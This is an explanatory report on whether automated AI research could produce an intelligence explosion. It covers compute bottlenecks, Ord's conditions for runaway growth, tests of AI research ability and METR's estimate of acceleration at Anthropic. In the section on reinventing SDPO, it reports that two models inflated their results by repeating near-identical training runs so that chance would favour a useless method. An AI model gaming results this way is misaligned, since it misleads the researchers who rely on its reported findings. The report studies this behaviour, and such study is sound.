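Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what AI companies bought. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company minimising costs will use more computing power per employee. The increase is larger when computing power can more easily replace labour. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in relative wages leads to a 2% rise in computing power per employee. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

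In the basic version, Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity σ at 2.58, which would make chips a weak bottleneck. When they replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its leading models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more thinking could not make up for a lack of experiments.

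The same purchases can support both answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose that wages stay constant, the price of computing halves, and a company responds by using four times as much computing power per employee. That implies a σ of 2. But suppose that training its leading models also comes to require ten times as much computing power. Each full-size experiment now costs five times as much, and the company can run only 40% as many per employee. The number of experiments per employee has fallen proportionally less than their price has risen, which implies a σ of about 0.57.

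The large difference between the two estimates counts against the basic version, because taking account of model size should have made little difference if raw computing power were the right input. But the data on experiments are poor. Based on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, Whitfill and Wu set research computing at a third of training computing for every company and year. They therefore assumed that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate that accounts for model size could be badly wrong. The basic estimate is also sensitive to method, and fell to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, when they calculated computing prices differently.

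Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a very different split from the one Whitfill and Wu assumed. An error in the split would matter little if it were the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment that gives research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

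### Ways round a shortage of experiments

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the case, based on evidence from other industries, that computing power will be a bottleneck. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital run from about 0.45 to 0.87. Applied to AI research, they would limit the speed-up on fixed chips to between 2 and 100 times. The estimate for American manufacturing, about 0.7, gives a limit of roughly six times.

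Forethought doubts that these figures apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate them from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, but an explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. Most estimates also cover short periods. A factory that suddenly doubles its staff may have too few machines at first, but it can reorganise the work over several years. AI systems that think very fast might reorganise research within days or weeks.

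The figures also describe the effect of hiring more workers rather than smarter ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. The sample is small, but the result fits the common view that choosing experiments well saves a lot of computing power.

If more efficient software halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can also run twice as many experiments with such models. Sceptics reply that only experiments near the size of the leading models count, and those models keep growing. Forethought answers that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. This is good evidence that progress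 is not strictly limited by the number of near-full-size experiments. But the total computing power for experiments also grew enormously in those years, so the record does not show what would happen if that growth stopped.

Forethought thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In the table, those two values give similar results for a hundredfold rise in labour, but results that differ by a factor of about 16 for a 100,000-fold rise. A bottleneck of that strength would therefore end an explosion only after a lot of progress. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software progress on fixed chips could be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training computing power within a year. It bases that estimate on judgement and calls it very tentative.

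The formula may also be wrong. It is symmetrical, so an elasticity of 0.71 implies that unlimited chips could never make a fixed staff more than 5.7 times as productive. That is hard to reconcile with how much AI research has gained from more computing power. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* compares the formula with a Jones-style equation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that economists have tested such models against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates an explosion would bring.

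### Improvements that work only at large scale

Even well-chosen small experiments will mislead researchers if the best ideas work only in large models. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made language model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to trace the sources of that gain.

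Researchers first removed or replaced individual improvements in small models. Together, the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Even with published estimates for other improvements included, the total gain in efficiency was less than 100-fold.

They then compared two designs at several sizes: the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, and the Transformer, which is used in today's language models. Within the range they tested, the Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as performance improved. They estimated the advantage at about 77-fold for the computing budgets of 2017. Extrapolating to the budgets of 2023, they attributed a 352-fold gain to the switch to Transformers and a further 3.7-fold gain to a better balance between model size and training data. Counted in doublings, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain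 that the researchers could explain.

If computing budgets had stayed at their 2017 level, the Transformer's advantage would have stayed near 77-fold. Much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from this one design becoming more valuable as companies bought more chips. An explosion on fixed chips would lack that kind of gain, which is another reason to expect a lower r than past data suggest.

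Gundlach and colleagues also found that the measured rate of progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. They considered a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. The efficiency advantage of these models over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, but they are always about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

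The extrapolation is long, because the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Better settings for the LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap, and the study leaves out newer methods that train models to reason. The evidence still weakens Forethought's reply about small experiments, because researchers might discard an idea that looks unhelpful in a small model but would help in a large one. Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that a key crux of the debate is whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

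Progress would not necessarily stop if chip supplies did. Today's leading companies already have far more computing power than anyone had in 2017, so they could still use a new design that works only at today's scale, although finding one would be the harder part. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers the argument for a bottleneck suggestive but the evidence shaky.

Training data could also be a bottleneck. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared model designs and datasets from 2019 with later ones. On a simple reading, the results suggest that better data produced most of the progress up to 2024, but a small test would understate the value of designs that improve with scale. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considered objections such as the years it might take to record millions of examples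 of every job, and concluded that a lack of data would slow an explosion without preventing it.

### Steps that AI cannot speed up

Some research steps may remain beyond AI even with plenty of chips and data. Tadepalli's model allows for a larger gain than Amdahl's law, which Lambert and Thorstad both use, because people can leave the tasks that AI has taken over and concentrate on the rest. If s is the share of tasks that only people can do, the most that research output can rise with a fixed staff is:

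(1/s)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. When σ is 0, no task can make up for another, and a human share s of a tenth gives the same tenfold limit as Amdahl's law. With Tadepalli's figure of 0.61 for σ, cutting s from a tenth to a hundredth raises the limit from about 370 to about 134,000. A bottleneck that looks severe today might therefore last only until the next model.

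Waiting time is different, because extra staff cannot make a training run finish sooner. Suppose that designing a new model takes three months and training it takes another three. If AI systems design ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks from six months to 3.3, and even instant design would only cut it to three. Getting below three months requires faster training.

### Ord's two conditions for infinite growth

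Ord makes this waiting time central to the mathematics of an explosion. He calls it the generation time, meaning the time for one trip round the loop. The power rule from the first section leaves it out because it treats improvement as continuous, with each gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice AI improves in steps, like the volume of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume jumps about every tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone.

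Suppose each trip round the loop adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. If each trip takes six months, capability rises more than three-millionfold in two and a half years. It is still finite at every date, because only a finite number of trips fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the trips get shorter but never take less than, say, a day. If improvement were continuous, the same rule would make capability infinite at a definite date.

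Ord proves that growth made of such steps has a mathematical singularity only if it meets two conditions:

1. **The Zeno condition.** The generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many trips fit into a finite time.
2. **The boundlessness condition.** The gains from all the trips together exceed every finite limit.

Trips of one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, halving each time, meet the Zeno condition because they add up to two years. The condition is not met if the trips take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, because that total grows without limit, though so slowly that a million trips take only about 14 years.

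Exceeding one condition cannot make up for missing the other. Ord compares two loops. In the first, the nth trip around the loop takes 1/n years and multiplies capability (A) by 2^A. Capability grows extraordinarily fast but never becomes infinite. In the second, the nth trip takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds just 1/n to capability, yet capability becomes infinite after about 101 years. For a singularity, shortening the loop matters more than getting a lot out of each trip.

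Solomonoff's example of AI systems doubling their own speed passes this test because each doubling takes half as long as the last. Ord credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with showing that a milder speed-up also passes, in which the machines' speed grows with the square of the generation number. Growth in proportion to the generation number is too slow.

The doubling time can shrink even when the Zeno condition does not hold. In the example with six-month trips, the average doubling time falls from six months on the first trip to 17 days on the fifth, though every trip takes equally long.

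Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can redesign the software around its model in seconds, but better pretraining takes months. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would soon run out of things to improve if everything else stayed the same.

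### From shorter loops to a ceiling

If generation time has a minimum, Ord expects an explosion to go through phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at the pace they set.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the loop gets shorter, so the growth rate rises. Growth is super-exponential.
3. The loop reaches its minimum length. If each trip still adds the same percentage, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
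4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off, as in an S-curve.

Suppose each trip around the loop improves capability by 20%, and the time per trip shrinks from a year to a month. Growth would speed up from 20% a year to about ninefold a year, then stay at that rate. That would be a huge change, but capability would not become infinite in a finite time. The third phase depends on each trip continuing to deliver the same percentage gain. If each trip instead added a fixed amount, capability would eventually grow linearly.

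The upper limit on capability matters as much as the speed of improvement. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict some chaotic systems. One limited to the energy of a single star might be less capable than one that could use the energy of a galaxy, but spreading through the galaxy would take a very long time.

Other ceilings could be much lower. Even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and neural networks may never come close to the best possible algorithm. Training data lack much of what people know but never write down. A system could become so large and complicated that further changes stop helping, much as Allen's complexity brake suggests. The first AI in the chain could also have a flaw that its successors never overcome.

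If one of the lower ceilings applied, an explosion might end with machines that are well beyond people in some fields and still poor in others. Ord notes that people often imagine it ending instead in something like perfect rationality. Individual parts of the software can also reach a ceiling early. For example, Cunningham and colleagues point out that code using chips at 50% of their capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

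### How the choice of scale changes the curve

There is no agreed scale for intelligence, and the choice of scale can change the shape of a curve, as with the chess ratings in the first section. An Elo lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. If a program's lead over the same opponent grows linearly, from 400 to 800 to 1,200 points, its odds grow exponentially, from about 10 to 1 to 100 to 1 and then 1,000 to 1.

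Ord shows that researchers can test for a singularity using either a measure or its logarithm, because if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm does too, only more slowly. The choice of measure still matters if one can go to infinity while another cannot. For example, METR's time horizon could become infinite if an AI completed every task of the kind in the benchmark without error, but the AI might still be unable to learn on the job or come up with original ideas.

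Many models of an explosion measure how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing power, so Ord calls what they describe a "labour explosion". Recent training methods rely on results that a computer can score, so even unlimited efficiency might not help much with tasks where this is impossible. But these models leave out that AI could use its labour to make itself more intelligent, so they may underestimate what would happen.

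### Why past returns cannot settle the question

Even with a good scale, past returns cannot show whether growth will run away, as the first section noted. In a continuous model, the time to reach infinity is the sum of the times needed for every small gain from the present level upwards, including gains at levels of capability that nobody has observed.

If researchers measured AI progress while capability rose a thousandfold along the hyperbola from the first section, with a rate of change of 0.1 × A², two futures would fit their data equally well. If the rule continues to hold, capability becomes infinite about four days after the measurements end. If growth instead becomes exponential at the rate it has just reached, capability never becomes infinite. Conversely, a loop with weak returns today can become strong enough later to run away.

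In this example, the difference would hardly matter to anyone living through it, because even in the exponential future capability doubles every two and a half days. Whether growth is heading for infinity is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The length of the loop is a better guide, because it limits how often developers and governments can check one system before its successor arrives. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

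## Can AI do the inventive part of AI research?

Even a very short self-improvement loop will stall if AI systems cannot supply the new ideas that each cycle needs. Researchers have tested AI on work ranging from speeding up an existing program to answering an open research question. AI systems now far outdo skilled people at speeding up programs. But in two studies from the second half of 2026, they failed to produce research that experts would accept or a training method as good as a recent human one.

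### Improving a fixed score

Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and tells it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

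The comparison is with less than a day of human work, so it does not show how far a person could get in a month. A large speed-up also need not involve much invention. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, cite a benchmark on which one program became 142 times as fast because a standard library of fast routines replaced plain Python code. That change is useful, but experienced programmers already know the technique.

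Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in a second test, on whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while a team of Claude agents that designed every experiment themselves closed 97%.

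The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times the combined hours of two people working a 40-hour week, and used about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so some of what the agents found may have worked only in the small test setting.

A later Anthropic study had more success with transfer. Agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Their best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large, though people had again chosen what to measure.

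### Everyday research tasks

OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete tasks that its own researchers delegate, without anyone stepping in. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. On tasks that would take four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

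Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from better choices of task. Success varied widely by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

Real tasks are better evidence than a benchmark, but the 46% figure doesn't measure the share of research that AI can do. Researchers have little reason to delegate work they expect an agent to get wrong, and they decide that a task is worth doing before they delegate it.

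In interviews with OpenAI, its staff credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. They said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They still criticised the agents' research judgement, though one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

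Anthropic tested judgement more directly, using 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%.

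Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the 64% figure does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The judge may also have favoured suggestions that resembled its own. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments.

### Two rejected papers

Some developers have tested AI on whole research projects by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts. Three failed before producing a finished paper, and the fourth produced a paper that was accepted by an experimental venue that required an AI system as first author.

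Acceptance at a conference is weak evidence of good research. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents research questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. An author of each paper then graded the agent's attempt.

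One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for AI use, a separate budget for experiments and full web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The human authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But they gave the finished papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

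The agents did badly once their first ideas ran into trouble. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways to detect unusual data and, when these failed, concluded that no method of that kind would work, which the human grader called "a huge leap".

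AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

If AI can recognise good research more easily than it can produce it, developers could use AI reviewers to train better AI researchers. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but note that both papers reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

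Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The human authors had also worked on their questions for months. The core research team, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, openly doubts that runaway self-improvement is near. To limit the effect of its own expectations, the team asked 12 co-authors for predictions before the experiment. The co-authors' median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%, and most expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, which did not happen.

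The team repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using different software to run the agent. This agent found better data but used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days. It too contributed nothing new, so the failure was not limited to one model.

### Reinventing a hidden method

Epoch AI set AI agents a narrower task with a numerical score (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents tried to invent a training method as good as SDPO, a method people had recently published that trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the SDPO paper each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time and a strong existing method to improve on, but had no internet access.

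GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar training time and left out gains from outside the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 devised a method that did not improve performance.

Both models exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better. Similarly, the best of ten attempts at a game will usually beat a single attempt, even if the player has not improved. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Kirgis and colleagues found no such cheating by the main agents in their study. Those agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

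Epoch also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several failed experiments. None of these models fully matched the original. Owen and Bye conclude that having an idea and carrying it out are both still difficult for AI. This complicates the common view that people have the ideas and AI does everything else.

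The test may be harder than it looks, because SDPO is a published success and researchers rarely publish the many methods that fail. Epoch compared the models with the original paper, not with a new human team on the same budget, and such a team might not have matched SDPO either. Fable 5's score is also weak evidence of what Anthropic can do internally, because Kirgis and colleagues report that the company deliberately limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research.

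AI does occasionally beat a human solution. In one run on *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark that also hides the human method, an agent beat the solution from a paper that a leading conference had highlighted, but it could not do so reliably. An unreliable agent can still be useful if testing its ideas takes little time and compute, but much less so if each test requires a long training run.

### Does AI take only the easy gains?

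Cunningham and Shetty compare AI research to picking apples. A robot picks quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches, while a person is slower but can reach the whole tree. If λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then:

share of apples left = λ × e^(−h − a) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h)

Here h is the amount of work humans do multiplied by how quickly they find apples, and a is the same product for AI agents. The first term describes the low apples, which both can pick, and the second describes the high ones, which only people can pick.

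Suppose that agents can reach 40% of the apples and find them ten times as fast as people for the same money. If one unit of spending lets agents pick 63% of the apples within their reach, the results are:

| Units of spending | Picked by agents alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |
| 20 | 40% | 86% |

Cunningham and Shetty estimated that in March 2026, agents could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as a professional could in a week to a month. Running an agent twice would not double the gain, and running more agents does not help once the easy improvements have been found. Agents would seem much better than people at research in a short contest, but much worse in a long one.

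In this model, each new AI system brings a burst of progress that soon runs out. Progress sustains itself without people only if each system improves its successor by more than its predecessor improved it. That requires there to be many useful discoveries just beyond the reach of today's systems.

A public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible gives some evidence that AI has contributed less than human inventors. By early 2026, 77 successive records had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4. Muon, a training algorithm invented by people, cut the time by 21% and later spread to much larger models, while two contributions made with AI cut it by only about 1% each. But Kirgis and colleagues cite a later project in which AI agents reportedly beat the contest's human baseline, which suggests that AI can now do more of this work.

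The model's weakness is that it defines a low apple as anything AI can pick, so a sceptic can respond to any AI success by saying that the apple must have been low. The model is testable only if someone says in advance which discoveries are out of reach. Cunningham and Shetty did this, loosely, for pretraining. They expected agents to struggle to improve pretraining because learning whether a change works at large scale is slow and expensive. Seven months later, OpenAI's staff credited Codex with helping to find pretraining insights, an early sign that agents can make some of these discoveries too.

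### What the mathematical proofs show

In 2026 AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures. This is the best evidence so far that AI can have important new ideas. Many able mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the conjectures, so the problems were hard rather than neglected.

AI's earlier successes in mathematics were more open to that objection. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao on a large collection of problems posed by Paul Erdős. AI had helped to solve about 50, with some 600 left, and Tao thought it was mostly "knocking off the easiest". He compared AI tools to machines that can jump two metres in the air and clear the lowest walls in a mountain range, and thought they might clear a few more after the next big advance in models. The famous proofs show that AI can now help to solve some of the hardest problems too.

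A proof is an unusual kind of invention, though. People had already stated the conjectures and decided that they mattered. A failed attempt uses only computing time, and a computer can check every line of a proof written in a formal language. AI can therefore make a huge number of attempts and keep the one that works. Tao also observed that AI tools tended to either solve a problem or fail completely, and were bad at finding useful intermediate steps. The agents in the two rejected projects needed to find such steps when their first hypotheses failed.

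Checking results takes work even in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. A mistaken idea about pretraining could take much longer to expose, because the decisive test may be a months-long training run.

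Mathematical ability should therefore carry over best to parts of AI research with quick and reliable tests, such as designing faster algorithms. It is less clear that this ability helps a researcher choose which question to study or predict a large model's behaviour from a small experiment. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met Epoch's standard for its own employees on real tasks from its work. This result shows that top benchmark scores do not guarantee good work of other kinds, although the tasks did not test invention.

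The two failed research tests also used models older than the strongest of late 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. The failures are good evidence about AI's research abilities in mid-2026 but weak evidence about its abilities in 2027.

### How much invention AI research needs

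Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research a great deal even if it never becomes a good judge of research questions. In its view, breakthroughs such as the Transformer are years apart, and most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI is already good at much of that work.

But rare ideas may account for a large share of the gains, as the Transformer did in Gundlach and colleagues' study. If that pattern holds, AI that only refines existing methods will run short of large improvements until someone has another such idea. Kirgis and colleagues concede they do not know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research like the projects they tested.

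Anthropic estimates that setting directions makes up less than 10% of the work. If the share were 5% and only people could do that part, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to twentyfold, even if AI did everything else instantly. That would transform the field, but research could accelerate further only if AI took over some of the remaining 5%.

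## Is AI progress already speeding up?

If AI is already doing useful AI research, models should be improving faster than they did before it could help. Anthropic's models probably are. It is harder to tell how much of the speed-up comes from AI, or whether the pace will keep rising, as an intelligence explosion would require.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees working inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models, which METR did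 not test itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and someone can grade the result. Agents may be improving at a different rate on open-ended research, which they did badly, as the last section described.

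The main public measurement comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the error in each model's score. The estimate also depends on METR's assumption about how difficulty is distributed across the benchmark tasks. Under other analysis choices it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any speed-up, so the index alone cannot show whether AI progress is speeding up.

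When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later progress look too fast. Another is that rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. In that case, their inflated scores could hide some of the real acceleration, and 1.4 would be too low.

A faster year could also come from one exceptional model. If an index has been rising by 10 points a year, a single jump of 9 extra points and a lasting change to 19 points a year both produce a gain of 19 points after one year. After two years, the gains are 29 and 38 points. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The newer internal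 models make a lasting change more plausible. Including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration it saw in October 2026. If progress was twice as fast as before, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure of their own.

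METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which began in late 2025. It thought causes other than AI probably played a large part at the start, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they try far more of them.

So far, AI has mostly contributed by making human researchers more productive. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

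### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

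Outsiders would need these numbers to judge whether the feedback loop will grow stronger. In Tadepalli's simulations, for example, the rate of efficiency progress was the most useful input to measure. Without it, readers know that METR believes AI is the main cause but cannot check its reasons. Publishing the numbers might not settle the question, though, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

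METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. It acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

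Anthropic has incentives to report both faster and slower progress. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was urging the industry to slow down. Fast progress might attract investors. But under Anthropic's safety policy, a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI counts as a warning threshold, which gives the company a reason to prefer an estimate below a factor of two.

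In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

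### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Anthropic's best-known figure, the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer, fits a doubling of the pace better than it first seems to. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from the fact that coding is only part of research:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is a half and AI doesn't help with the other half, writing eight times as much code multiplies each researcher's output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

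The estimate that each researcher gets nearly three times as much done barely changes with how easily code and other work can substitute for each other. If substitution is hard, engineers could have produced eight times as much code by writing it 23 times as fast and spending much less time on it, because other work had become the bottleneck. If substitution is easy, they could have written code about five times as fast and spent much more time on it.

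Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a rough rule in which the overall pace of research rises with researchers' output to the power of 0.55. The table applies that rule to three sets of assumptions:

| Assumption | Useful code | Each researcher's output | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the work was coding, and the new code is as useful as the old | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
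| The same, but AI takes 1.83 times as many lines to do a job | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Only 30% of the work was coding, and the new code is as useful as the old | 8 times | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |

The 1.83 figure comes from a METR trial in early 2025 and is very uncertain. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase at Anthropic. Output per person rose from 2.5 to 5.8 times its old level in one quarter, and AI was already writing most of the code when that quarter began.

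Some of the extra code may not be worth much. Kwa's colleagues at METR use AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a web page for viewing long agent runs. METR's *Notes* also describes a study in which the people who maintain software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests. Anthropic counts only code that it has merged, which excludes outright failures but still includes code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI.

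Faster research speeds up progress in models by a smaller factor, because models also improve when companies train them with more computing power. If better software accounted for half of all progress and more computing power for the rest, research at 1.8 times the old pace would make models improve only 1.4 times as fast.

### Developers who felt faster than they were

People's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work have been unreliable. METR's 2025 trial randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task in their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers believed it had cut the time by about 20%.

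The trial used tools from early 2025, and inexperience with AI explains part of the error, so the slowdown itself is poor evidence about 2026. The gap between people's own estimates and METR's measurements is more worrying, because many later estimates rely on asking people. Kwa writes that METR could no longer measure the gain with a randomised trial because developers so strongly preferred to use AI. That preference suggests the tools had become useful, but it also left researchers without their best way to measure how useful they were.

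METR turned to asking people instead. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers, whose reports of a 1.4- to 2-fold gain appeared in an earlier section. Anthropic's staff have given higher figures:

| Date | Who answered | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic researchers, about Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 times (median) |
| March 2026 | 130 Anthropic research staff, about Claude Mythos Preview | 4 times (median) |
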